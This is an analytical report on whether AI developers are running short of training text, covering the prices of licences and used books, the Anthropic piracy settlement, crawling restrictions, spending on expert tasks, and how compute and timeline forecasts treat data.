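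A more practical reply is that AI systems could take over improving data. In the interview with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb is better described as an algorithmic improvement. Researchers achieved it by testing ways to scrape and filter the web rather than by paying experts to write, and an AI system could run the same tests. Greenblatt thinks growth in the web contributed much less. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments often take a person a few hours, and that the best models of spring 2026 could already handle tasks of about 12 hours.

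Patel and Han accept that their results are compatible with a large speed-up from automation. But most of their datasets are selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and faster research doesn't add pages to it. If there is a limit to how much selection can improve, automated researchers would reach it sooner. That limit could still be some way off. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sorscher and colleagues, in which a good enough rule for discarding examples made error fall exponentially with dataset size, much faster than the usual power law.

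Data made for later stages of training has no such fixed supply, because developers can keep creating new tasks. Patel doubts that such tasks will be enough for skills such as negotiation or running a company, where models may need records of expert judgement that are hard to collect. Greenblatt replies that models already improve at tasks they were not directly trained on, and that the recent growth in spending on human experts has mattered less than better methods for building training tasks. Greenblatt also estimates that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answers that data can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as oil is to an economy that spends only 1.5 per cent of its output on it.

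## What prices, contracts and access limits show about scarce data

If good training text is scarce, developers should be paying more for it and its owners should be restricting access. Both have happened since 2023, but unevenly. Developers pay publishers modest sums, buy used books in bulk and spend billions of dollars on expert work and training tasks. But most of the text they train on still costs them almost nothing.

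### Licences from publishers and platforms

In May 2024 OpenAI signed a multi-year licence with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the licence covers current and archived articles, which OpenAI may display in answers to users. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. The fee can't be converted into a price per token because it covers the right to display future articles as well as access to archived text.

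Newer deals seem to have even less to do with training. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, had logged 99 deals by September 2026 and thinks training is becoming a smaller part of them (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). In November 2026, Anthropic signed with the Associated Press, the first news publisher it had paid. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) links the deal to election night, when fresh results are more useful to a chatbot than old articles. The same month, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year licence between those two companies. Some deals also end lawsuits, such as the commercial agreement that settled the Brazilian newspaper Folha's case against OpenAI (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

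Reddit gives the clearest view of what a platform can charge for its data, because it publishes its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which $847 million came from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The remaining $48 million includes all of Reddit's income from data licences. The growth rates in the two reports imply that this remainder was about $35 million a year earlier, so it grew more slowly than advertising.

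Reddit's data customers together therefore paid it at most 0.5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, by Josh You's estimate. Reddit's shares fell 21 per cent in the summer of 2026 after it announced no new data licences with its results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). A severe shortage of text should have strengthened Reddit's position, since it owns one of the largest collections of human conversation. But developers may already have much of its older text from earlier crawls, in which case they would be paying mainly for new posts and legal permission.

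### The settlement over pirated books

The largest payment for training text is a legal settlement of at least $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to in September 2025 after three authors sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. This comes to about $3,000 per work, compared with a legal maximum of $150,000 per work (Willison, 2025). A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese account of the book trade.

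The settlement's $3,000 per book is a poor measure of what a book is worth as training data. It reflects the damages a jury might have awarded, and Anthropic paid it after using the books, when it could no longer decide against buying them. The $1.5 billion settlement also covered only about 500,000 works, while Anthropic had downloaded roughly 7 million files, so it paid about $210 per file downloaded.

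An earlier ruling in the same case probably did more to change prices. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that exception to keeping a library of pirated books. A developer in the United States could therefore buy a second-hand copy, scan it and train on it without paying the author.

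The option of buying a copy limits what a developer will pay for a licence. In November 2024, before the ruling, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split between author and publisher. In 2026, according to 钛媒体, Oli Huggins, an executive at the technical publisher Packt, said that developers were offering about $10 per book for a permanent training licence. The books and buyers were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the ruling. But $10 is close to the price of a used copy, as one would expect if buying the copy were the alternative.

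The law is not settled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He suggested that better evidence could defeat a fair-use defence. In July 2026 Hachette, Elsevier and other publishers sued Google, arguing that it had trained on books they had supplied only for limited uses such as Google Books. A licence therefore also protects an AI developer against legal risk, and its price could rise after a ruling against developers even if text did not become scarcer.

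### Bulk buying of used books

Anthropic began buying books on a large scale in early 2024, under the internal name Project Panama. Its executives wanted Claude to learn "how to write well" from books instead of imitating low-quality internet writing, according to court documents described by Euronews (2026). The company bought tens of thousands of books at a time from used-book dealers. A contractor then cut off the spines and scanned the pages.

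Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, according to a Washington Post article excerpted by Price (2026) in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. That is around $10 a book, although the true average could be a few dollars or several tens of dollars. The final count and total cost are redacted, but Harici quotes a contractor's proposal to scan between 500,000 and 2 million books in six months.

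Booksellers around the world noticed a surge of similar orders in 2026. James Payne, a dealer in Brooklyn, roughly doubled sales from a year earlier by selling titles such as *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*. The buyers used names like "Blue Finch Project" and did not haggle, according to Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

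At first nobody could prove who the buyers were. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* drew attention to ISBNdb, a book database that advertised bulk buying for AI companies. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb then removed the offer and said publicly that it had only been testing interest and had never bought, scanned or sold a book. Many accounts still describe ISBNdb as the middleman.

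Better evidence comes from *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), which reports that a bookseller agreed to hide a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books. The device ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where staff cut up and scan books. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to improve its products. This identifies the buyer of one order, but Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) reports that sellers were still guessing in December who had placed many others. Anthropic told reporters that buying books is common in the industry and that its programmes do not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian ones.

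The most useful figures on price come from Jessica DuPont, a bookseller in New York state. *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (Edwards, 2026) reports that DuPont's orders through the marketplace Alibris rose from one or two a month to as many as 60 a day in March 2026. DuPont raised prices by 10 per cent and the orders kept coming. They stopped after about two months, by which time DuPont had earned $38,000 after a 20 per cent commission.

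The buyers must have paid about $47,500 in total. At 60 single-book orders a day for two months, that would be $13 a book. The average price was probably higher because 60 orders a day was the peak.

A buyer who ignores a 10 per cent price increase clearly values the book at more than its price. But this scarcity does not push prices up for long, because a developer needs only one copy of each title. Staff at the Amazon warehouse scan barcodes to weed out duplicates, according to an employee interviewed for *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026). Once a developer has bought the titles it lacks from a shop, it has no reason to return. Demand therefore appears as a burst of orders for books that few other people want.

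The employee also described whole pallets of Japanese books, many new and still sealed, along with German and Russian ones. This fits with web text being scarcer in languages other than English, but two other motives could explain the purchases equally well. Books contain text that is not on the web, and anything printed before 2022 is almost certainly free of machine-generated writing.

### The cost of a million tokens

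Comparing these prices requires a common unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters, about the compute-optimal size for 10²⁶ FLOP, and rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. One pass over a million tokens then costs

6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $8.40

The table's figures for books are based on a length of 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, so a million tokens is ten books. Its main figure for new writing is based on Epoch AI's example of 10 million paid writers, with their combined wages assumed to be $300 billion a year. The table also includes a lower estimate from *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025), which assumes slower typing but much lower pay.

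| Purchase | Assumed price | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one pass | $2 per chip-hour | $8 |
| Used book, scanned | $10 to $20 a book | $100 to $200 |
| Book licence, 2026 offers | $10 a book | $100 |
| New writing at minimum wage | $3.85 an hour, 30 words a minute | $1,700 |
| New writing, Epoch AI's example | $300 billion for 70T words | $3,400 |
| Book in the Anthropic settlement | $3,000 a work | $30,000 |
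| Book licence, HarperCollins offer | $5,000 a title | $50,000 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 15th edition | $32 million for 40 million words | $640,000 |

Whether text is worth buying depends on what the developer would use instead. If the alternative is free web text with a yield of q, each good token replaces 1/q poorer ones. For a single pass, the good text saves compute worth

(1/q − 1) × $8.40

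per million tokens. With a yield of 0.4, the saving is about $13, far below the price of a scanned book. But a developer can use the book again. Four passes are worth about 3.7 fresh tokens for each token in the book, which would take 9.3 tokens of the poorer text to match. The saving rises to about $45 per model, so the book pays for itself after two to five models.

Good text is more valuable for larger models, because every poor token costs more to process. For a 20-trillion-parameter model, the compute-optimal size for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, one pass over a million good tokens would save about $250 at the same chip price. That saving would make used books worth buying for a single training run.

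Text priced at $3,400 or more is too expensive to replace ordinary web pages. A developer would pay that much only for something those pages don't provide, such as a worked solution to a problem that no one has published. The expensive rows therefore show prices for particular knowledge or legal safety, and a developer has no reason to buy trillions of tokens at those rates.

Books are also too few to end a general shortage. The 2 million in the contractor's proposal would hold about 0.2T tokens, less than a sixth of FineWeb-Edu. ISBNdb lists 111 million titles, according to 钛媒体. A developer that could find them all would get about 11T tokens for $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute would cost a similar amount, $1.3 billion at $2 per chip-hour. The books would add about a tenth to the stock of good distinct text and postpone its exhaustion by six or seven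 weeks. The actual gain would be smaller, because the list counts different editions of the same book separately.

### Paying the people who wrote the text

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

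These ratios provide a check on the compute figure above. Dividing $1,700 by 6,000 gives a training cost for DeepSeek-V3 of about 29 cents per million tokens, close to the 31 cents the compute formula gives for its 37 billion active parameters.

The ratio is likely to fall because writing a token costs the same whichever model trains on it, while processing it costs more as the model grows. For the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that would be compute-optimal with GPT-6 Astra's compute, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 70. Writing the 56T tokens would still cost roughly $96 billion.

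The assumed wage is deliberately low, and the most obvious objection is that nobody could hire competent writers on those terms. Thirty words a minute is an ordinary typing speed and leaves no time for research, thought or revision. At that speed and wage, an academic paper would take under three hours and cost $11. *Britannica* would cost about $86,000, but its publisher spent about 400 times as much on the 15th edition, excluding printing. Even within data work, hourly pay ranges from about $1 to $50, which would put the cost per million tokens between $440 and $22,000.

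A median across countries also gives small and large countries the same weight, regardless of who wrote the text. Much of the web is in English, and many of the people who write it live in countries where wages are far above $3.85. An estimate based on who writes web pages would be higher.

Other objections suggest that the estimate is too high as a guide to what developers should pay. People have already written the text, usually for their own reasons, so a developer needs permission to use it but does not need to pay for the work again. Several developers can also train on the same page and share its cost. The method counts every word equally, so a spam page is valued as highly as a textbook page of the same length, and each near-copy adds to the total again.

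Kandpal and Raffel also discuss whether AI developers should have to pay for training text at all. Some people think a company owes nothing for training a model on a blog post, just as a programmer who earns a promotion after reading one owes its author nothing. Compulsory payment could also leave AI development to the richest companies. Of ten organisations Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue for the text used to train a recent model, and three would have owed more than all of it.

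They suggest that researchers should look for "price-optimal" models, which divide a fixed sum of money between text and compute. The loss formula gives a rough answer. Let r be the price of a token divided by the cost of the compute to train on it once. At the best split,

β × B/D^β = (1 + r) × α × A/N^α

When text is free, r is 0 and this is the usual compute-optimal condition. If a token costs as much as the compute used to train on it, r is 1, and the best amount of text for a given model size falls by a factor of about 6.6, from 20 tokens per parameter to about 3. In practice, developers would also repeat the text they had bought. Developers who overtrain behave like buyers who pay almost nothing for most of their text.

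### Limits on crawling

Website owners have restricted access much faster than prices have risen. Their main tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains used in AI training data. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, a public web dataset, and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

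Websites continued to restrict AI crawlers after that audit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, introduced a one-click option to block them in September 2024. In July 2025 it said that more than a million customers had chosen this option, and it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. These counts measure websites, not tokens, so they cannot be used to extend Longpre and colleagues' figures directly.

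If developers obeyed every restriction and lost all the restricted text, they would run out of data sooner. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, losing 5 per cent of the stock would make them run out about three weeks sooner, losing 28 per cent four or five months sooner, and losing 45 per cent about eight months sooner. Restrictions would harm the quality and freshness of the data more than its quantity, because the best-maintained sites are the most likely to block crawlers.

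The actual loss is probably smaller. A robots.txt file is only a request, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore such files. A new restriction also doesn't remove pages from archives that developers already hold, so it mainly affects text published since the last crawl and gives an advantage to companies that collected their data early. A site may block crawlers because they overload its servers or because chatbots take its readers, so the spread of blocking does not prove that owners think their text has become more valuable for training.

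In July 2025 Cloudflare also started testing a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each page. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives an error message with the price. At an illustrative price of one cent a page, a million tokens from pages of average length would cost about $5.70. This is less than the cost of the compute to train on them once, and the developer could reuse the text. But if a developer kept only 6.5 per cent of the tokens, as FineWeb-Edu's stricter filter does, the cost would rise to about $88 per million tokens kept, close to that of a scanned book. Such charges would encourage developers to decide which sites are worth visiting before they crawl them.

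### Spending on experts and tasks

Developers spend far more on new data for the later stages of training than Reddit and News Corp earn from licences. Epoch AI estimates that the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic are in the billions of dollars. These costs include environments, which are simulated workplaces and problem sets for reinforcement learning. Data suppliers have grown with this spending, and Surge AI's revenue has passed $1 billion.

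Snorkel AI used to sell software for labelling data and now sells finished datasets, which specialists help to design. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that a funding round in 2026 valued the company at more than $3.5 billion, three times its value a year earlier, and that its revenue had grown 18-fold. The growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting revenue, and the valuation reflects investors' expectations of future demand. Together with Epoch AI's figures, though, they suggest that buyers now compete more for expertise than for volume.

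Problems written by experts would be very expensive if developers used them as ordinary text. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 to write a 1,000-word problem and a program that checks the answer. As text, the problem costs $800,000 per million tokens, more than *Britannica*. But if a model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the developer gets 10 million tokens of practice for the same $1,000. That is $100 per million tokens, about the same as a scanned used book, not counting the compute for the attempts.

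Developers would probably spend heavily on tasks even if web text were unlimited, because few web pages come with a reliable way to score new answers, and developers want models to do jobs that people seldom write down in full. Rising revenue at Surge AI or Snorkel AI is therefore good evidence of a shortage of expert tasks, but weak evidence that developers are running out of text for pretraining.

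## How forecasts of AI compute and capabilities treat data

Most forecasts of AI progress start from compute, because it has grown steadily and outsiders can estimate it. Forecasters differ much more over how to treat data. Some treat it as a limit on the size of a training run, and others as a cost that rises as good text gets scarcer. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability don't include data as a separate factor, so a shortage of text would not change their predicted dates.

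### Data as a ceiling

In its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The trend has held so far. Two years of fourfold growth gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, close to the 9.4 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

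Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. Latency is the minimum time a cluster of chips needs to process one batch of text, which limits how many batches fit into a run of several months. The last column gives the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
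| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

The data range is by far the widest, mainly because it includes images and video. To add these to text, Epoch AI needed to know how many text tokens an image is worth. A tokenizer for images turns a picture into a list of codes, and one efficient design uses 32 codes from a set of 2,048 (2¹¹). A typical text tokenizer chooses each token from a set of about 65,000 (2¹⁶). An image code therefore carries 11 bits and a text token 16, which makes the image worth

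32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

Epoch AI used a central guess of 22 tokens for each image and each second of video. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which together come to about 440 trillion tokens, almost as much as the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Public audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion.

The figure of 22 tokens is very uncertain. A 2020 study of tiny pictures implied only 2 to 4 tokens per image, while Meta's Chameleon model used 1,024. Video is also repetitive, so a second of high-definition video takes up only about a tenth of the storage of one good photograph. Epoch AI settled on a range of 2 to 290 tokens, which makes the same images and video equivalent to between 40T and 5,800T tokens.

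Epoch AI estimated that 400T to 20,000T effective tokens would be available by 2030, after allowing for filtering and repetition. Its example for the top of that range starts with 2,000T tokens of text and a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video. At 100 tokens per image or second of video, the total is 6,000T tokens. If that stock doubles by 2030, filters remove 80 per cent and developers train on the rest for 10 epochs, the result is 24,000T effective tokens.

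At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of D tokens supports a training run of 6D²/20 FLOP. This gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 400T tokens and 1.2 × 10³² for 20,000T. The published limits are slightly higher because they match another range in the same report, 450T to 23,000T. Because compute grows with the square of D, a fiftyfold uncertainty about data becomes an uncertainty of several thousandfold about compute.

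Power is the tightest constraint because its middle estimate is the lowest. Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 gigawatts of that total used for ordinary computing. It assumed that the largest developer would get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and could use 80 per cent of its share for one training run. That run would have about 8 gigawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 6. Chips are the next tightest constraint, with enough production in the median case for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

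However, this ranking depends on including images and video. A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820T tokens, and 500T tokens of text support only 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding the central estimate of 440T tokens from images and video brings the total to 940T, which is just enough. Epoch AI's claim that images and video would allow runs ten times larger is harder to reproduce, because runs of that size need three times as much data, and adding images and video at its central estimates less than doubles the total.

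The calculation also counts a video token as equal to a text token, although Epoch AI itself warned that images and video might do little to improve reasoning. If each image or video token were worth a tenth of a text token, they would add 44T effective tokens instead of 440T, and data would limit a training run to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In the central case, data would then become a constraint before power, but only about seven months earlier if training compute grows fourfold a year. Overtraining would make data a constraint even sooner.

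### Synthetic data in the 2025 report

The following year, Google DeepMind commissioned a broader forecast from Epoch AI. *AI in 2030* (2025) concludes that data will not run out by 2030, although human-written text might. It argues that growth can continue if either synthetic data or images, audio and video prove useful enough to be worth the effort, but it gives no new ceiling in tokens.

Synthetic data matters much more in this argument. In 2024 Epoch AI thought synthetic data could raise the ceiling but left it out of the estimate because the evidence was mixed. By 2025 Epoch AI had a concrete example in reasoning models, which developers were training with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during training. Compute could therefore keep growing quickly even if human-written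 data grew slowly.

The 2025 report also raised the estimate of how much images, video and audio might increase the available data, from threefold in the 2024 summary to tenfold or more. Epoch AI based the new figure on existing tokenizers and noted that models still did worse than people on questions about pictures, even though these were simpler than the questions in text benchmarks. It expected developers to use more of this data in the near term, but was unsure whether the increase would continue.

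Epoch AI found that datasets for language models had grown 2.7 times a year, while training compute had grown 4 to 5 times. Compute-optimal training would have needed only 2 to 2.2 times as much text each year, so tokens per parameter must have grown roughly 1.6 times a year. If datasets kept growing 2.7 times a year, they would go from the 36T tokens used to train Qwen 3 in 2025 to about 5,200T in 2030, ten times the raw text of the indexed web.

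Ordinary chatbot output would not fill that gap, since several years of it at OpenAI's 2024 rate would total only a few hundred trillion tokens. Usage has grown since then, and developers could generate more on purpose, but they would have to pay for the generation, any simulated environment and often a second model to judge the results. Once developers can use synthetic data, the limit on data depends on how much compute they will use to produce it.

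Some compute forecasts can leave out data with less risk. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, based on investment and how developers divide their compute. A shortage of text would limit the largest models long before it limited the number of models above this threshold, because developers can train on the same web pages and a compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 18T tokens.

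### Nesov's forecast and sparse models

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) treats data as a burden that grows with compute. Nesov estimated that the largest training runs would grow from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 to 4 × 10²⁷ in 2026 and 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. The computers for the 2028 run would cost about $140 billion and, on the same trend, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Nesov thought no developer could raise the latter sum unless AI had become a huge commercial success.

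Compute would then grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of the previous six years would take another 22 years. Text would run short at about the same time, so each increase in compute would also bring a smaller improvement.

Because leading developers had moved to mixture-of-experts models, Nesov expected text to run short sooner than most forecasters did. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues measured how this design changes the best use of compute. They trained models that left between 0 and 98 per cent of their experts (the blocks of parameters the model chooses between) idle for each token.

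At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but used fewer on each token. Each token therefore took less compute to process, so the same budget covered more tokens. Halving the number of active parameters doubles the number of tokens a fixed budget covers, which raises the ratio of tokens to active parameters fourfold. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five compute budgets.

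From one of Abnar and colleagues' charts, Nesov estimated that a model using one expert in eight needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one using one expert in 32 needs six times as many. Meta had found an optimum of about 40 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, so Nesov used 120 and 240 for the sparse models. With a ratio of r tokens per active parameter, the amount of text is

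D = √(r × C/6)

| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 (one expert in 8) | 240 (one expert in 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115T | 283T | 400T |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408T | 1,000T | 1,414T |

Nesov's figures of 400T and 1,400T are therefore correct for a ratio of 240. On these assumptions, a single run in 2026 would have used the whole effective stock of text, two years before the median date from Villalobos and colleagues.

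The sixfold multiplier is much less certain than the arithmetic. Abnar and colleagues used 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP per run, so applying their result to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of at least four million. The formula they fitted for loss also gives smaller multipliers. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it implies the sparse models need roughly two and three times as many tokens per active parameter, instead of three and six.

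The formula cannot settle the question at larger scales. Extrapolated to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it gives dense and sparse models almost the same ratio, an implausible 0.1 tokens per parameter. It was also less accurate for very sparse models, explaining 99 per cent of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68 per cent in held-out runs with 98 per cent of experts idle. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well but leaves its size at the frontier uncertain. Reducing the multiplier from six to three would cut the text needed by 29 per cent.

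The compute estimate for 2026 also looks too high. It assumed that a developer would use a new data centre with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a single pretraining run of about three and a half months. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about a quarter of the 2026 estimate and would imply 194T tokens at 240 tokens per active parameter. Nesov has since lowered both the compute and the ratio in the revised guesses for 2027.

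### Whether repetition fills the gap

Nesov expected developers to repeat text. They could use about 80T distinct tokens five times for the 2026 run. The 2028 run would need about 100T tokens used 14 times, which Nesov thought might work to some extent but "probably not that well". The formula for repeated text gives those 14 passes a yield of between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on how quickly repeats lose value. That would be a substantial loss, but the model would still learn much more than from one pass.

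A reply in the LessWrong discussion *The data wall is important* had argued that repetition makes public text sufficient even for training runs costing $100 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100T tokens used five times would support 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than Nesov's $140 billion system could provide. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the same text would support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the ratio of tokens to parameters, which a developer can partly choose. A developer short of text could train a denser model, which needs less text but more compute to reach a given loss.

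Small models would run short of text first. The October 2024 post *Musings on Text Data Wall* points out that developers can train them on far more text than is compute-optimal. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters, like Llama 4 Scout, on 400T tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A shortage could therefore end gains in small models while the largest models still had enough text.

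### Objections to the forecast

One reader of Nesov's post suggested that very large datasets already repeat themselves in substance. Twenty explanations of the same equation might teach a model little more than ten explanations read twice, and descriptions of 10,000 churches might teach the same general lesson. Repeating such a dataset would then bring less benefit than experiments on small datasets suggest, which would make the data shortage worse. A reply pointed out that scaling laws already include this redundancy, which is one reason each doubling of data brings a smaller gain. That answers the objection for fresh text, but it does not show how many times a 100T-token dataset is worth repeating.

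Another reader questioned whether scaling laws apply when quality falls, as it will if developers use their best text first. A different participant replied that even unoriginal text helps, because a model needs many examples of rare facts and ideas. A fact that appears once in every 100 billion tokens is still rare in a dataset of several trillion. This explains why extra text can still help, but a forecast that uses the standard loss formula will be too optimistic if that text helps less per token than earlier text.

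Other objections concerned compute. One reader modelled chip supply instead of spending and expected growth of about 1.55 times a year after 2028, since chip factories would keep expanding and chips would keep improving. Nesov reached a similar figure by assuming investment would grow 10 per cent a year, and accepted that the second 2,000-fold increase might come around 2045 instead of 2050. Another reader expected that if compute growth slowed in 2029, progress would not slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use new computers well.

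The most important uncertainty was whether training on checked tasks could replace training on text. Nesov cited a study that let models attempt each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when given only a few attempts, but the original models did better with enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally, so pretraining would still limit what models could do.

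One reader replied that developers could repeat the process. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model solve on its first attempt what it used to solve once in 100 attempts. The developer could then pretrain a new model on those solutions, and it would solve still harder problems once in 100 attempts. The reader thought this most plausible in mathematics and programming but was unsure how many rounds would work. The Claude Sonnet models that improved with almost no change in pretraining loss show that benchmark scores can rise without more text, but not whether the process can continue indefinitely.

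Some readers also suggested video, which Nesov expected developers to use if they had compute to spare. One reader, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, warned that methods for text may not work for video. A language model chooses the next token from about 65,000 possibilities, while there are vastly more possible next video frames.

### Timeline models without a data term

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities usually multiply training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, then estimate when it will reach the required level. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reviews several of these forecasts before presenting its own.

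In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. Cotra then projected growth in compute and efficiency, and reached a median date of 2050 for AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. According to the AI Futures Project, Cotra did not project the supply of data. Tom Davidson later kept the brain-based target and added the effect of AI systems taking over AI research, which brought the date forward to 2040.

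Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the whole economy. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. That increase automates more work, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings, according to the AI Futures Project.

Epoch AI says that GATE "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs, particularly data availability, cost, and quality". It acknowledges that this could make the model's dates too early, and lists data as one of four priorities for future work. The omission matters more in GATE than in a forecast that extends recent trends, because GATE allows investment to grow far beyond today's levels and doesn't make compute less useful when it outgrows the supply of data. Epoch AI thinks the problem could be most serious for physical work, where developers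 may have to collect data with robots or experiments.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, directly addressed data scarcity in *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027. He added up the gains he expected, in factors of ten, from compute, more efficient algorithms and better ways of using models. Silverton Consulting's *The Data Wall* describes a shortage of good text as one of the main obstacles in the essay, but Aschenbrenner treated the shortage as a reason for wider uncertainty and did not subtract it from the total. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticised the essay for basing its dates on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

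According to the AI Futures Project, the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, counted only labour as an input to software progress and left out both data and the compute used for experiments. Its successor adds compute for experiments. It starts from METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long the coding tasks they can complete would take a person. The project extends the trend in time horizons and adjusts it for changes in compute, labour and automation.

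The new model also has no separate variable for data. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, writes that it implicitly assumes "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". This assumption was still in place in mid-2026, after the project had started to also use revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers to set its dates.

The assumption is reasonable for the recent past. Models improved partly because developers found more and better data, so the trend in their abilities already includes those gains. A forecaster who extends the trend and adds a separate gain for better data would count the effect of data twice. The assumption becomes doubtful if text runs short, because the trend would then include gains that developers can no longer repeat.

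Automation makes the problem worse. If AI systems speed up algorithmic progress, the model speeds up data progress by the same factor. Suppose better data supplies two-thirds of efficiency gains, as small experiments suggest, and automation makes all other research four times faster without changing the pace of data improvements. Overall progress would then be only twice as fast:

1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2

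The real effect should lie between two and four, since AI systems can also design better filters and create new training tasks.

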